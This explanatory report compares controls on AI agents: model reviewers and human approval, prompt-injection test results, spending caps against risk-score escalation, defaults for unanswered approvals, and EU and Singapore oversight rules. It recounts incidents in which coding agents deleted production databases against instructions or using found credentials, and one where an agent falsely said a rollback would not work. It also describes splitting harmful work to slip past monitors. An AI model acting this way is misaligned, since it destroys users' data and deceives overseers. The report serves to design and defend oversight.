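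Kev-27B rarely refused a correct change but let through 69 of the 101 incorrect ones. No question covered the mistake in 42 of the 101, because the questions came from the airline's policy and these changes conflicted with what the customer wanted. Even a perfect model answering the same questions would have missed them, so better questions might help as much as a better model.

Even if only 0.4% of harmless calls are wrongly refused, a session with 26 such calls has about a 10% chance of at least one wrong refusal. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, included a refusal, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". Wrong refusals alone could produce that figure in sessions of this length. A wrong refusal usually does little harm, since the agent can try another way.

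Anthropic also commissioned a test of planted instructions from the company Trajectory Labs. It consisted of 72 scenarios, each run ten times:

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 with auto mode | 0% |
| The latest Claude models without permission checks | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with full access | 19.03% |

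These results show little about how well auto mode works as a reviewer, because the Claude models resisted almost every attack without it. With Codex, attacks succeeded about 69% less often under Auto-review than with full access. Full access also removes the sandbox, so part of that difference may be due to the sandbox rather than the reviewer. The test left out both companies' browser safeguards, and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review before Anthropic published the results.

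### The case for a person and the case for a model

A person may know things that aren't recorded anywhere. An employee at the shop may know that a customer called yesterday to cancel the refund, which a model can't take into account if nobody wrote it down. Wang and colleagues argue that people will keep this advantage however capable models become, because some requests are ambiguous and only the user knows what they meant.

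A person can also be held accountable for a decision. In the Kubernetes design, the log records which engineer approved the restart, so the company can ask that engineer why, then correct a misunderstanding or change a bad procedure. But the record doesn't show that the engineer read the request, and someone with six seconds per decision can't reasonably take full responsibility for each one.

The argument for using a model is that it is fast, can check every command at any hour, and doesn't become careless after the fiftieth. For most routine steps, the realistic alternative is a person who has stopped reading the prompts or switched them off, and auto mode is probably safer than either. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action.

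The main objection to a model reviewer is that it may make the same errors as the agent. Wang and colleagues also object that an attack that manipulates the agent might work on a reviewer of the same kind. Anthropic reduces the risk of manipulation by limiting what the classifier sees, but that doesn't help if both models misunderstand a command in the same way. As Anthropic first described it, auto mode's classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Codex's reviewer is another Codex agent, so in both products one company supplies the agent and its reviewer. A different prompt and a narrower job make the reviewer more independent, but neither company's account includes a measurement of how much.

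There is some indirect evidence of shared errors. *Think Before You Act* cites a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which a decision model similar to Kev-27B and ordinary language models made overlapping mistakes when they graded answers. Kev-27B is also a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B, one of the agents in the airline tests. It sent back an average of 0.03 proposals per task from that agent, compared with 0.08 from Claude Opus 4.6, an agent with similar success rates. This could mean that Kev-27B overlooked mistakes that it would also have made. But the figures are only about five and 12 proposals in 150 attempts, and on telephone support the gate helped the Qwen agent a great deal.

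### Using a model first and a person for the rest

In many designs, a model handles the clear cases and a person decides the rest, so the person gets fewer requests and has more time for each. In the earlier example, the classifier flagged only 483 of 100,000 actions.

The benefit depends on what the person can overrule. In Anthropic's study, auto mode blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused six that auto mode allowed. These counts make it possible to calculate how many commands would have run under four arrangements:

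| Who decides | Dangerous commands that run, out of 1,053 |
|---|---|
| The tester alone | 910 (86.4%) |
| Auto mode alone | 116 (11.0%) |
| Auto mode first, and the tester decides whatever it blocks | 916 (87.0%) |
| Both must approve | 110 (10.4%) |

The third arrangement is the common one, and here it loses all of the model's benefit, because the testers would have approved most of what the model had caught. This is a worst case, because the testers didn't know that a classifier had objected and had many routine prompts to deal with. A person who sees only a few requests, each with a warning and a reason, should do better, but the study didn't test this.

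The fourth arrangement is slightly safer than the model alone, with six more catches, but it goes back to having a person review every prompt. The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. Some commands seem to be hard for both people and models, so a second reviewer adds less than the two separate detection rates would suggest.

Claude Code usually avoids the problem in the third arrangement because, after a refusal, the agent first looks for a safer way to do the task, so many refusals never become a question for the user. It also helps that users can't approve certain actions within auto mode, which prevents them from approving those actions with the same click they use for everything else.

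Another approach is to send a person only the cases the model is unsure about. A company could refuse steps that the model considers at most 5% likely to be acceptable, allow those above 95%, and ask a person about the rest. This requires a model that can at least rank steps correctly. Given one correct and one incorrect airline change, Kev-27B rated the correct one higher about 75% of the time on shorter inputs and 85% on longer ones. The agents in the previous section that estimated their own chances of success managed only 51–58%, though on much harder programming tasks. *Think Before You Act* recommends reserving human review for uncertain or high-impact decisions but did not test this.

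A model could also learn from users' past answers. Wang and colleagues cite AutoPermissions, a research system that predicted people's decisions about data access with 85.1% accuracy. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how often those people said yes. In Claude Code, a program that always predicted "approve" would be right 97% of the time. Another problem is that a model trained on the answers of people who click without reading would learn to approve dangerous steps.

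A company can measure its own reviewers the way Anthropic measured the testers, by occasionally inserting a dangerous request that cannot run. Adding harmless requests that look unusual would show how often reviewers refuse requests they should approve. The same set can test a model reviewer, and checking how often it makes the same mistakes as the human reviewers would show how much a second opinion adds.

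## How do cost-based and escalation-based controls differ?

A spending cap and an escalation rule can both trigger the same question to a person, the cap because a session has become expensive and the rule because a step looks dangerous. Cost here means the cost of the agent's model calls, not the money it pays to others.

| | Cost-based control | Escalation-based control |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Money spent on model calls | Estimated danger of a step or session |
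| Does the quantity add up? | Yes | Points do, probabilities don't |
| When the signal arrives | As the money is spent, often after many steps | Before the step, if the policy recognizes it |
| What it bounds | Total spending and, roughly, the number of model calls | Which steps can run without a decision |
| Typical errors | Stops long but useful work, misses cheap harm | Asks needlessly, misses dangerous steps, gets wrong answers |
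| Effect of splitting work into small steps | Little, if every step counts toward the same total | Each step may look harmless |

### Adding up money and adding up risk

Two sessions that cost $5 each cost $10 together, but probabilities don't add this way. If two independent steps each have a 60% chance of breaking a rule, the chance of at least one violation is 84%, not 120%.

The expected number of violations does add up, to 1.2 in this example. For their risk budget, Kaptein and colleagues add up the violation scores of all tasks, each taken at the task's last step, and require the expected total to stay within a limit B. With B = 0.1, the company accepts an expected 0.1 rule-breaking tasks at any moment. In principle, then, a company could cap risk the same way it caps spending.

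Counting only the last step's score can miss risk from earlier steps. In the data-leak example, the email scored 0.6, but any step that sends nothing outside scores 0. If the agent sends the email and then saves a local note, the task adds 0 to the total. A spending record doesn't have this problem, because money spent in the middle of a task stays in the total. A company that wanted a risk budget would have to carry earlier scores forward, and it would also need calibrated probabilities, which few companies have.

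### Before or after the damage

In an agent's loop, the model call costs money, but any damage comes from the tool call that follows. A cap on model spending can refuse the model call only before anyone knows what the model will propose. If the model proposes deleting a database and the harness runs the deletion, the database is gone by the next spending check, and the total has risen by a couple of cents. An escalation rule can examine the deletion before the harness runs it.

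Cost-based controls are better than escalation-based ones at catching an agent stuck in a loop of searches. No single search looks dangerous, so a rule that judges each step separately won't escalate any of them, but the growing bill is a sign that something is wrong.

Splitting work into smaller steps also weakens escalation more than it weakens a spending cap. Kaptein and colleagues warn that someone could manipulate an agent into reaching an approval request through a series of innocent-looking steps that together break a rule. Splitting doesn't help an agent get around a spending cap, because a hundred steps at 5 cents cost as much as ten at 50 cents, and splitting usually raises the total. To get around the cap, an agent would put as much as possible into one step.

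### One session under both controls

Suppose the shop's agent reads a web page, opens a confidential file, repeats a failing search 400 times, emails a customer and deletes a database. The spending policy has the caps from the earlier ticket example, a soft one at $2 and a hard one at $5. The risk policy asks before any email or deletion once the session's score has passed 60. Both run in log-only mode, so the session continues to the end. All the numbers are invented:

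| Step | Cost | Total spent | Points | Score after | Spending policy | Risk policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a web page | $0.03 | $0.03 | 20 | 20 | allow | allow |
| Open a confidential file | $0.05 | $0.08 | 50 | 70 | allow | allow |
| Repeat a failing search 400 times | $8.00 | $8.08 | 400 | 470 | ask at $2, block the model at $5 | allow |
| Email a customer | $0.03 | $8.11 | 5 | 475 | nothing new | ask |
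| Delete a database | $0.02 | $8.13 | 100 | 575 | nothing new | ask |

The searches account for 98% of the cost and do almost no harm. The deletion accounts for a quarter of one percent.

With only the spending policy, the system first asks an employee for approval after the 96th search. If the employee approves, the agent reaches the hard cap after the 246th. Under a policy like Omnigent's, it then switches to a cheaper model, finishes the searches, sends the email and deletes the database without asking again. A cap that stopped all work would have prevented the deletion, but only because the searches happened to come first. If the agent had started with the deletion, it would have spent only 2 cents by then, too little to trigger either limit.

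With only the risk policy in force, the shop pays for all 400 searches before anyone hears about the session. The policy then holds both the email and the deletion.

The risk policy also depends on the order of the steps. If the deletion came first, the score before it would be 0, so the policy would allow it and add the 100 points only after the database was gone. To prevent this, the policy has to count the proposed step's own points before it decides, or the shop needs a separate rule that always holds deletions. Blocking actions only once an agent "has accumulated enough risk", which Zaharia and colleagues present as an advantage of contextual policies, is too late when a single step can destroy a business.

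### Replit, July 2025

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days in July 2025 building an app with the coding agent of Replit, a development platform. According to AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), which reproduces an article from The Register, he reported $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan after three and a half days, and more than $200 on the day before his July 17 post. The Stack reproduces his July 18 post on X, in which he said the agent had deleted the entire database.

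SaaStr's own account says the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. The agent ran the destructive commands after some of its database queries came back empty. Three safeguards were present, in some form:

- Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to make changes. Replit had no way to enforce the freeze, so it was only an instruction.
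- The app had a preview version for development, but it used the same database as the live version.
- Replit had a rollback function. The agent wrongly stated that it would not work, and Lemkin recovered the data by trying it anyway.

Fortune (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable". Within 72 hours he announced separate databases for development and production, better rollback and a planning-only mode in which the agent cannot change anything. SaaStr objected that a planning mode does not really enforce a freeze. Separating the databases protects more, because it works regardless of what the agent has understood. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database.

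Most of this story comes from Lemkin himself. The agent's statement that it had "panicked" is weak evidence of the cause, since the agent also produced false information about the rollback.

### PocketOS, April 2026

On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. It did this with one call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*.

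The agent was working in staging when it hit a credential mismatch. PocketOS founder Jer Crane writes in a post quoted in 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* that the agent decided "entirely on its own initiative" to fix the mismatch by deleting a storage volume. Abdelwahab writes in Railway's account of the incident, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that the agent found an access token on the user's computer and sent the deletion request straight to Railway's API. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers tokens limited to one project.

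Railway already had protections, but mostly outside its API. Users had 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made in the dashboard, while the API deleted volumes immediately without asking for confirmation. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, Crane blamed this design more than the model and also pointed out that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

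PocketOS began to rebuild its records by hand. Tom's Hardware reports that Railway then restored the data, apparently in full. Abdelwahab says that Railway keeps separate off-site backups for disasters and that the deletion had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on May 1 that deletions through the API can now also be undone for 48 hours. The company has also delayed the deletion of backups and plans to make clearer how much access each token gives.

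### An owner who was watching

A third case shows that an escalation can reach the right person and still fail. In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to AWS. The agent worked with Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and records what it manages in a "state file". *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (alexeyondata newsletter) says Grigorev had left this file on his old computer, so Terraform began to create everything again. He noticed the surprisingly long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to remove only the duplicates.

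He then gave the agent an archive from the old computer. The agent unpacked it and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live infrastructure of his course platform. When the agent announced that it would run "terraform destroy", Grigorev let it continue because the explanation "looked logical". The command deleted two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups he could see. AWS found another copy and restored it about 24 hours later.

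Grigorev caught the first mistake when he saw a list of what Terraform was creating. He missed the second when he had only a plausible sentence to go on, and a list of what the command would delete might have helped him catch it. He now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command himself. He has also enabled deletion protection and keeps backups that Terraform does not manage.

### Would either control have acted?

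The answers below are inferences from the published accounts. Nobody has replayed these sessions with the controls in place.

| Incident | Spending cap | Score based on data read earlier | Rule that holds every deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Probably, but before the deletion and for another reason | Probably not | Yes, if it covered the agent's database commands |
| PocketOS | Very unlikely | Probably not | Only if it recognized a deletion inside a web request |
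| Grigorev | Unlikely | Probably not | Yes, but he might have approved it |

A daily cap of $100 would have interrupted Lemkin on July 16, two days before he reported the deletion. He would probably have raised the cap, since he wrote in his post about the charges that he was "not even mad about it". Replit would then have known that he accepted the bill, but not whether the agent could delete data.

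In these accounts, the agents were doing ordinary development work and then took one destructive step. None mentions a secret document or suspicious web page that would have raised the session's score beforehand. A fixed tier that denies or holds deletions in production therefore fits these cases better than a score that builds up.

Even a fixed rule has to recognize the step it applies to. PocketOS's agent sent the deletion command in the text of a general web request, using a credential it had found, rather than through a tool called "delete database". A gateway that checked only the agent's approved tools would have missed the request. A check on shell commands could have caught it if someone had written a rule for this API or a classifier had recognized the command.

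All three owners recovered their data using rollback and copies that the deletion did not reach. Neither a spending total nor a risk score provides a way to restore data. But recovery is not guaranteed. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work after an agent got access to a production server.

These incidents all involve destroyed data, so they make spend caps look worse than they are. Escalation rules would look worse in a sample of runaway bills, such as Khan's catalogue.

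### Can spending stand in for risk?

The best argument for a spending cap as a safety measure is that it needs no theory of what might go wrong. A risk score counts only the dangers that somebody thought to list. A cap applies equally to a bug, a planted instruction and an agent that is pursuing the wrong goal, because all of them need model calls:

largest number of calls = cap ÷ cost of the cheapest call

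If a $5 cap stops all work and each call costs at least 2 cents, an agent can make at most 250 calls before someone has to intervene. This limits any harm that takes many steps, such as copying customer records one at a time or trying thousands of passwords.

Kaptein and colleagues' example policies include a related rule whose score rises steadily with the number of steps and reaches 1 at a set maximum. If the maximum is 250, the score at step 125 is 0.5. Combined with the 0.6 for an email after level-three data, this gives 1 − 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.8, so the same email is more likely to need approval in a long session. The rule counts steps, so it doesn't depend on prices. But Kaptein and colleagues have seen tasks take anywhere from a handful of steps to thousands, so a single maximum would be either too strict for long tasks or nearly useless for short ones.

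The main objection is that harm per dollar of model spending varies too widely for spending to represent risk. If losing the database in the invented session would cost the shop $20,000, the deletion would cause a million dollars of damage per dollar of model spending, while the searches would cause almost none. No cap solves this, because any cap that allows the agent one model call also allows it to propose a deletion in that call.

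A spend cap also limits activity less tightly than dividing the budget by the price per call suggests. A $5 budget covers 250 model calls at 2 cents each, but 1,250 at 0.4 cents. A hard cap that moves the agent to a cheaper model therefore allows more steps per dollar, which helps the agent finish its task but weakens the limit on unattended activity. The cap also doesn't limit how much each call does. With 250 calls, an agent could send 250 emails through a tool that accepts one recipient at a time, but a tool that accepts a list could send 10,000 at once. A script that the agent starts may keep running without further model calls.

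The objection is convincing for single destructive steps. For harm that grows with the number of steps, a spend cap is a useful backstop if it stops the work and each tool call can do only a little damage. A company that wants a cap mainly for safety should limit steps or running time directly, since money is only a rough measure of either.

Payments to others are an exception because the amount largely determines the possible loss. A mistaken $140 refund costs about $140, so a limit on payments controls both cost and risk.

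### What a soft cap adds

A spending cap alone misses the cheap deletion, and an escalation rule alone can miss the expensive loop. A soft cap covers part of this gap because it escalates to a person when spending reaches a set amount. In the invented session, the question at $2 gives an employee a chance to stop the agent about $6 earlier.

When a spend cap pauses an agent and asks an employee whether to continue, the request is more useful if it describes what the agent has been doing. An employee who sees only "This session has cost $2. Continue?" is likely to approve quickly, especially if they expected the task to be expensive. If the request shows that the last 96 calls were the same failed search, the employee can tell that spending more won't help. It could also mention that the agent has read an outside web page and a confidential file, which would help the employee judge the danger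 better than the cost does.

Approval to spend more should not count as approval for anything else. If the employee lets the session continue, the risk policy must still require separate approvals for the email and the deletion, because someone who wants the search to continue may not want the database deleted.

The two controls can also influence each other. For example, a policy could require approval for emails at a risk score of 60 in a new session, but at 40 after the session passes its soft spending cap. In Omnigent, this requires a single policy that tracks both spending and risk. Deletions in production should have a separate rule that applies from the first step, regardless of spending.

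## Which controls need a human decision to work?

In the invented session, both policies eventually require a decision from an employee. If the agent runs at three in the morning, nobody is available to make it. Some controls still limit the agent in that case, while others do nothing until a person acts.

People can make decisions at four points:

- Someone writes the rule. At the shop, a manager decides to hold refunds above $100.
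- Someone authorizes work in advance, for instance by signing a payment mandate or approving an agent's plan.
- Someone answers a question while the agent is running.
- Someone reviews the agent's work afterward and reverses mistakes where possible.

Every control needs the first decision. Even with Sapien, where a language model writes the policies, people have to set the task and decide that tool calls must follow a policy. Only some controls need the third decision, which is the hardest to guarantee because a person has to answer while the agent waits.

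Reviewing an agent's steps after they run is easier to schedule but prevents less. Kaptein and colleagues describe a "retrospective" mode in which a policy engine reads the logs of completed steps. It can raise an alert, but too late to stop the step. They consider this mode a fallback for companies that don't control where the agent runs, such as customers of an outside service that provides only logs.

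### What happens if nobody answers?

This question has two parts: whether the control still limits the agent without a human decision, and whether the agent can continue its work. The table assumes that someone has already written the rule and authorized any payments in advance.

| Control | If nobody answers or intervenes | Does it still limit the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap | It refuses calls beyond the cap | Yes |
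| Rate limit | The agent continues at a limited speed | Yes, but its total use keeps growing |
| Automatic model switching | Another model continues the work | Yes, but only in which model it uses |
| Data-flow rule | It denies the forbidden step | Yes, if configured to deny rather than ask |
| Soft cap | The agent pauses, or continues after a warning | Depends on configuration |
| Risk-score prompt | The system holds, refuses or releases the step | Depends on configuration |
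| Required approval | The step does not run | Yes, unless configured to treat a timeout as approval |
| Advance payment authorization | The agent can pay within the agreed limits | Yes |
| Model reviewer | The model decides | Yes, but configuration decides what happens to cases it passes to a person |
| Manual shutdown | The agent keeps running | No |

Manual shutdown is the only control here that always needs a human decision, because it does nothing until somebody notices a problem. Even someone who is watching may be too slow to stop an incident like the deletion at PocketOS, which took nine seconds.

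Whether a control needs a human decision depends more on its response than on its trigger. Soft and hard caps both react to spending, but only the soft cap prompts a person for a decision. A rule that blocks outside email after the agent opens a confidential file works at any hour. If the rule requires approval instead, its effect when nobody is available depends on how the system handles unanswered requests.

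A hard cap can also lift automatically. Agent Assembly's *Policy Reference*, the documentation for a gateway that checks agents' actions, describes two responses when an agent exceeds its budget. "Deny" blocks individual requests but leaves the agent active, and "suspend" stops the agent until the budget resets. Under one sample policy, which allows $25 a day and $500 a month, an agent stuck in a loop could spend its full daily budget for 20 days before reaching the monthly limit. The cap works without a person, but somebody still has to find and fix the fault.

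### Five ways to handle an unanswered request

A system that asks for approval needs a rule for what to do if no one answers. It can wait, deny the step, let the request expire, pass it to someone else, or proceed.

Waiting for a response keeps the decision with a person. In Kaptein and colleagues' design, the engine saves the agent's progress when it pauses a step and resumes from there once someone decides. But a task can be on hold for days while circumstances change.

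Automatic denial suits runs that nobody is watching. Dreadnode's *Policies*, the documentation for a system that runs agents, describes a setting called "is_autonomous" that makes the system treat any question to the user as denied instead of waiting for an answer. The setting is off by default, so a company that writes its own policy for overnight runs and forgets to turn it on may find the agent still waiting in the morning.

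An agent may keep trying after a denial, so denial works better with a limit on steps. One of Dreadnode's sample policies turns questions into denials and ends the agent's turn after five steps. The counter restarts with each turn, so a program that keeps sending the agent new messages gives it another five steps each time.

Some systems deny by default without a timer. Under the AWS rule for share sales described earlier, the gateway refuses any sale that nobody has approved. A late approval works only if the agent tries again within an hour of receiving it.

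Agent Assembly's approval requests expire after five minutes by default, though companies can change this for each policy. Five minutes is short for people with other work. An employee who checks for requests every half hour has a one in six chance (5 ÷ 30) of seeing a request that arrives at a random time before it expires.

Agent Assembly's reference specifies when an approval request expires but not whether the held step is then refused or allowed. Before relying on expiry, a company should test this by letting a request for a harmless action expire.

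Passing the request to someone else makes an answer more likely. In Agent Assembly, a policy can specify which group receives its requests, such as a security team. If two people each have an independent 80% chance of answering in time, at least one will answer 96% of the time. But the chances are not independent if both people are asleep at the same time. Even a long chain of reviewers needs a default for when no one answers.

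The last choice is to proceed without an answer. This can make sense for a step that is easy to reverse, such as adding a label to a ticket, if someone reviews the log later. For a payment to a stranger, it removes the protection, because the money is sent without anyone approving it.

A company can also avoid many unanswered requests by running the agent only when people are available. Agent Assembly has a setting for active hours, such as 9:00 to 18:00 in a given time zone. The agent then can't work overnight, so the company may prefer to restrict only the tasks that are likely to need approval.

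### How the default turns a question into a block or a delay

An approval request that nobody answers blocks the agent's action only if the default is denial. If the default is approval after a 300-second timeout, the agent would still do everything it planned, but with a five-minute delay.

When people answer some of the requests, the result lies in between. Let q be the share of requests that someone answers in time and d the share of harmful steps that the reviewer catches. The share of harmful steps that run is

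default denial: q × (1 − d)

default approval: 1 − q × d

The next table uses the reviewer from the earlier $20,000 example, who catches 70% of harmful steps and wrongly refuses 2% of harmless ones:

| Requests answered in time | Default | Harmful steps that run | Harmless steps refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Either | 30% | 2% |
| 50% | Denial | 15% | 51% |
| 50% | Approval | 65% | 1% |
| 0% | Denial | 0% | 100% |
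| 0% | Approval | 100% | 0% |

When a system denies every request that reviewers don't answer, it becomes safer but less useful as they answer fewer requests. A company that measures only how many harmful steps got through may not notice that its reviewers have stopped answering.

Denial is not always the cheaper default. If a step has a probability p of causing a loss L, and refusing a harmless step loses work worth V, refusal without an answer is cheaper only if

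p × L > (1 − p) × V, or p > V ÷ (L + V)

If a transfer could lose $20,000 and the work is worth $50, refusing it costs less on average than allowing it when the chance of harm is above about 0.25%. The threshold for asking a person, calculated earlier, is 0.043%. A transfer with a 0.1% chance of harm is therefore worth asking a person about, but if nobody answers, allowing it costs less on average ($20) than refusing it ($50).

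This calculation assumes that refused work is lost. If the transfer can wait until morning, the delay may cost much less than $50, which would make waiting better than either default. The calculation also leaves out attackers, who can exploit default approval by acting at night or sending a flood of requests. If a reviewer can answer 60 requests an hour and an attacker triggers 600 an hour, at least 90% go unanswered. All of those steps would run under default approval, while under default denial the flood could block legitimate work but would not cause harmful payments.

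Kaptein and colleagues recommend timeouts that block by default when the policy engine is unavailable, much as PayPal's gateway rejects requests when its checking service is down. Blocking is also a sensible default when a step cannot be undone and the person asked to decide has not answered.

### Where law requires a person

Companies can't always choose for themselves whether to involve a person. Two EU laws require human involvement in some systems and decisions, and Singapore's government has published voluntary guidance on agents:

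| Rule | What it covers | Status | What a person must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Understand, override and stop the system |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Solely automated decisions with significant effects on people | Applies now | Intervene when an affected person asks |
| Singapore's framework | Organizations that deploy AI agents | Voluntary | Approve important steps and audit the agent's work |

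The AI Act's high-risk category has two parts. Annex III lists particular uses of AI in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and essential services, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Annex I covers products already subject to EU safety laws. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) notes that not every AI system in the Annex III fields is high-risk. An agent that ranks job applicants could be high-risk, while the shop's refund agent probably would not be.

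The Annex III rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, the date Kaptein and colleagues still use. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on July 27 and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives December 2, 2027, for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products.

### What Article 14 asks for

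Article 14 requires the developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight has to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting in which it runs. According to European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the amended law, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
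- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 mostly lists things a human overseer must be able to do, and it does not generally require a person to approve each step. The stop button is manual, so it needs someone watching. A company that leaves an agent alone overnight would be wise to add controls that work without a human response, such as a hard spending cap and a rule that blocks dangerous steps.

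Halting an agent "in a safe state" takes some planning. If an employee stops the shop's agent after it has paid a refund but before it has recorded the payment, another agent might later pay the refund again. The stop procedure therefore has to complete the record or mark the ticket for a person.

One part of Article 14 does require human confirmation when a system identifies someone by remote biometrics, such as facial recognition. The organization may not act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it, so the law makes denial the default if nobody responds. This requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

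A model reviewer such as Claude Code's auto mode can support this oversight but cannot replace it, because Article 14 refers to "natural persons". But Kaptein and colleagues argue that sending every action to a human reviewer "satisfies the letter of Article 14 while defeating its purpose". It may not even satisfy the letter, since Article 14 calls for effective oversight and specifically mentions automation bias. A reviewer who has six seconds per request and misses most dangerous commands is unlikely to provide effective oversight.

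### Automated decisions about people

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies whether or not an AI system is high-risk. It covers decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The law's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention.

The GDPR allows such a decision in only three cases: it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. It also requires safeguards, including the person's right to obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Unlike in an ordinary escalation, the affected person asks for the review, often after the decision, and a policy cannot exclude a case as too minor.

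In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), considered how much a score can influence a decision before the score itself counts as a decision. A woman was refused a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

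The CJEU held that producing the score can be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The CJEU reasoned that applicants would lose protection if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank generally could not, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

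The judgment suggests that having a person at the end of an automated process may not be enough. If a lender's agent scores loan applications and an employee almost always clicks to confirm its recommendations, a court might treat the score as the real decision. Hamburg's data protection commissioner drew a similar comparison on the day of the judgment, noting that organizations often use AI systems to prepare decisions, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*.

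However, the SCHUFA case involved two separate companies, so it does not settle how the rule applies to an agent and an employee in the same company. A high rate of agreement with the agent also doesn't prove that employees are careless. The lender would have a stronger case if employees had the applicant's file, enough time to read it and the authority to disagree with the agent, and if records showed that they sometimes disagreed.

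The amount of money at stake is a poor guide to whether Article 22 matters. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) describes a later CJEU case in which an operator refused a mobile phone contract for €10 a month because of an automated credit check.

Article 22 also complicates the choice of what happens by default when nobody reviews a request. If the lender's agent holds a loan application for review and the request expires as a denial, software has refused the applicant without human involvement, which is close to the law's own example. Denial protects the lender's money but can harm the applicant. For decisions like this, it is safer to keep the application open and pass it to another employee.

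The European Commission separately proposed amending the GDPR to move Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to the digital rights group EDRi (2026). EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that a draft compromise among member states dropped this change.

### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's government launched its guidance on AI agents in January 2026. MDDI's official announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), says the guidance recommends measures to organizations, and the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* calls it a best-practice guide. The guidance is for companies that build their own agents and those that use other companies' agents.

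Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026, updated in May and June). At the first level, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval for significant steps, such as any payment. At the third, it needs approval only for critical steps, such as payments above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions later.

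IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions but acknowledges that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It also recommends checking the reviewers, such as by tracking how quickly they respond and how often they overrule the agent. A reviewer who approves every request within two seconds is probably not evaluating them. In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA prefers approval steps enforced by software over instructions in a prompt, which the agent may bypass or "forget". It also advises against leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods.

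One of the framework's case studies shows how a company can reserve human answers for some of the work. Dayos, a business software company, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. It rated each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether human review was realistic. The last column follows from its rules:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do | If no engineer is available |
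|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request once the user confirms | The agent can still resolve it |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix | The fix does not run |
| 10% | Production changes, security settings | Nothing | The request waits for a person |

A reviewer regularly audits a sample of the first group. Dayos considers these actions fully reversible, but access requests may not be. If the agent gives the wrong person access to a folder, an engineer can remove the access later, but that person may already have read or copied the files. The audit might also miss the mistake, because it covers only a sample. The case study does not report how often the agent made mistakes or how many the audits found.

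### Why a spending cap is not human oversight

A spending cap does little to meet any of these requirements. It can stop a system, but only when spending reaches the limit, and the amount spent does not show whether the system's decisions were right.

An agent that screens job applicants at 2 cents each could reject 250 people before a hard cap of $5 stops it. If the system is high-risk, Article 14 would require that people be able to understand and reverse those rejections, and the cap does not help them do either. The cap also does not give applicants a person to whom they can object, which Article 22 may require.

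A soft cap would bring in a person, but only to approve more spending. An employee could agree to spend another $5 on screening without reviewing any rejections. To provide real oversight, the company would have to show that employee the applications and the agent's reasons, give them time to read both, and let them change the result.
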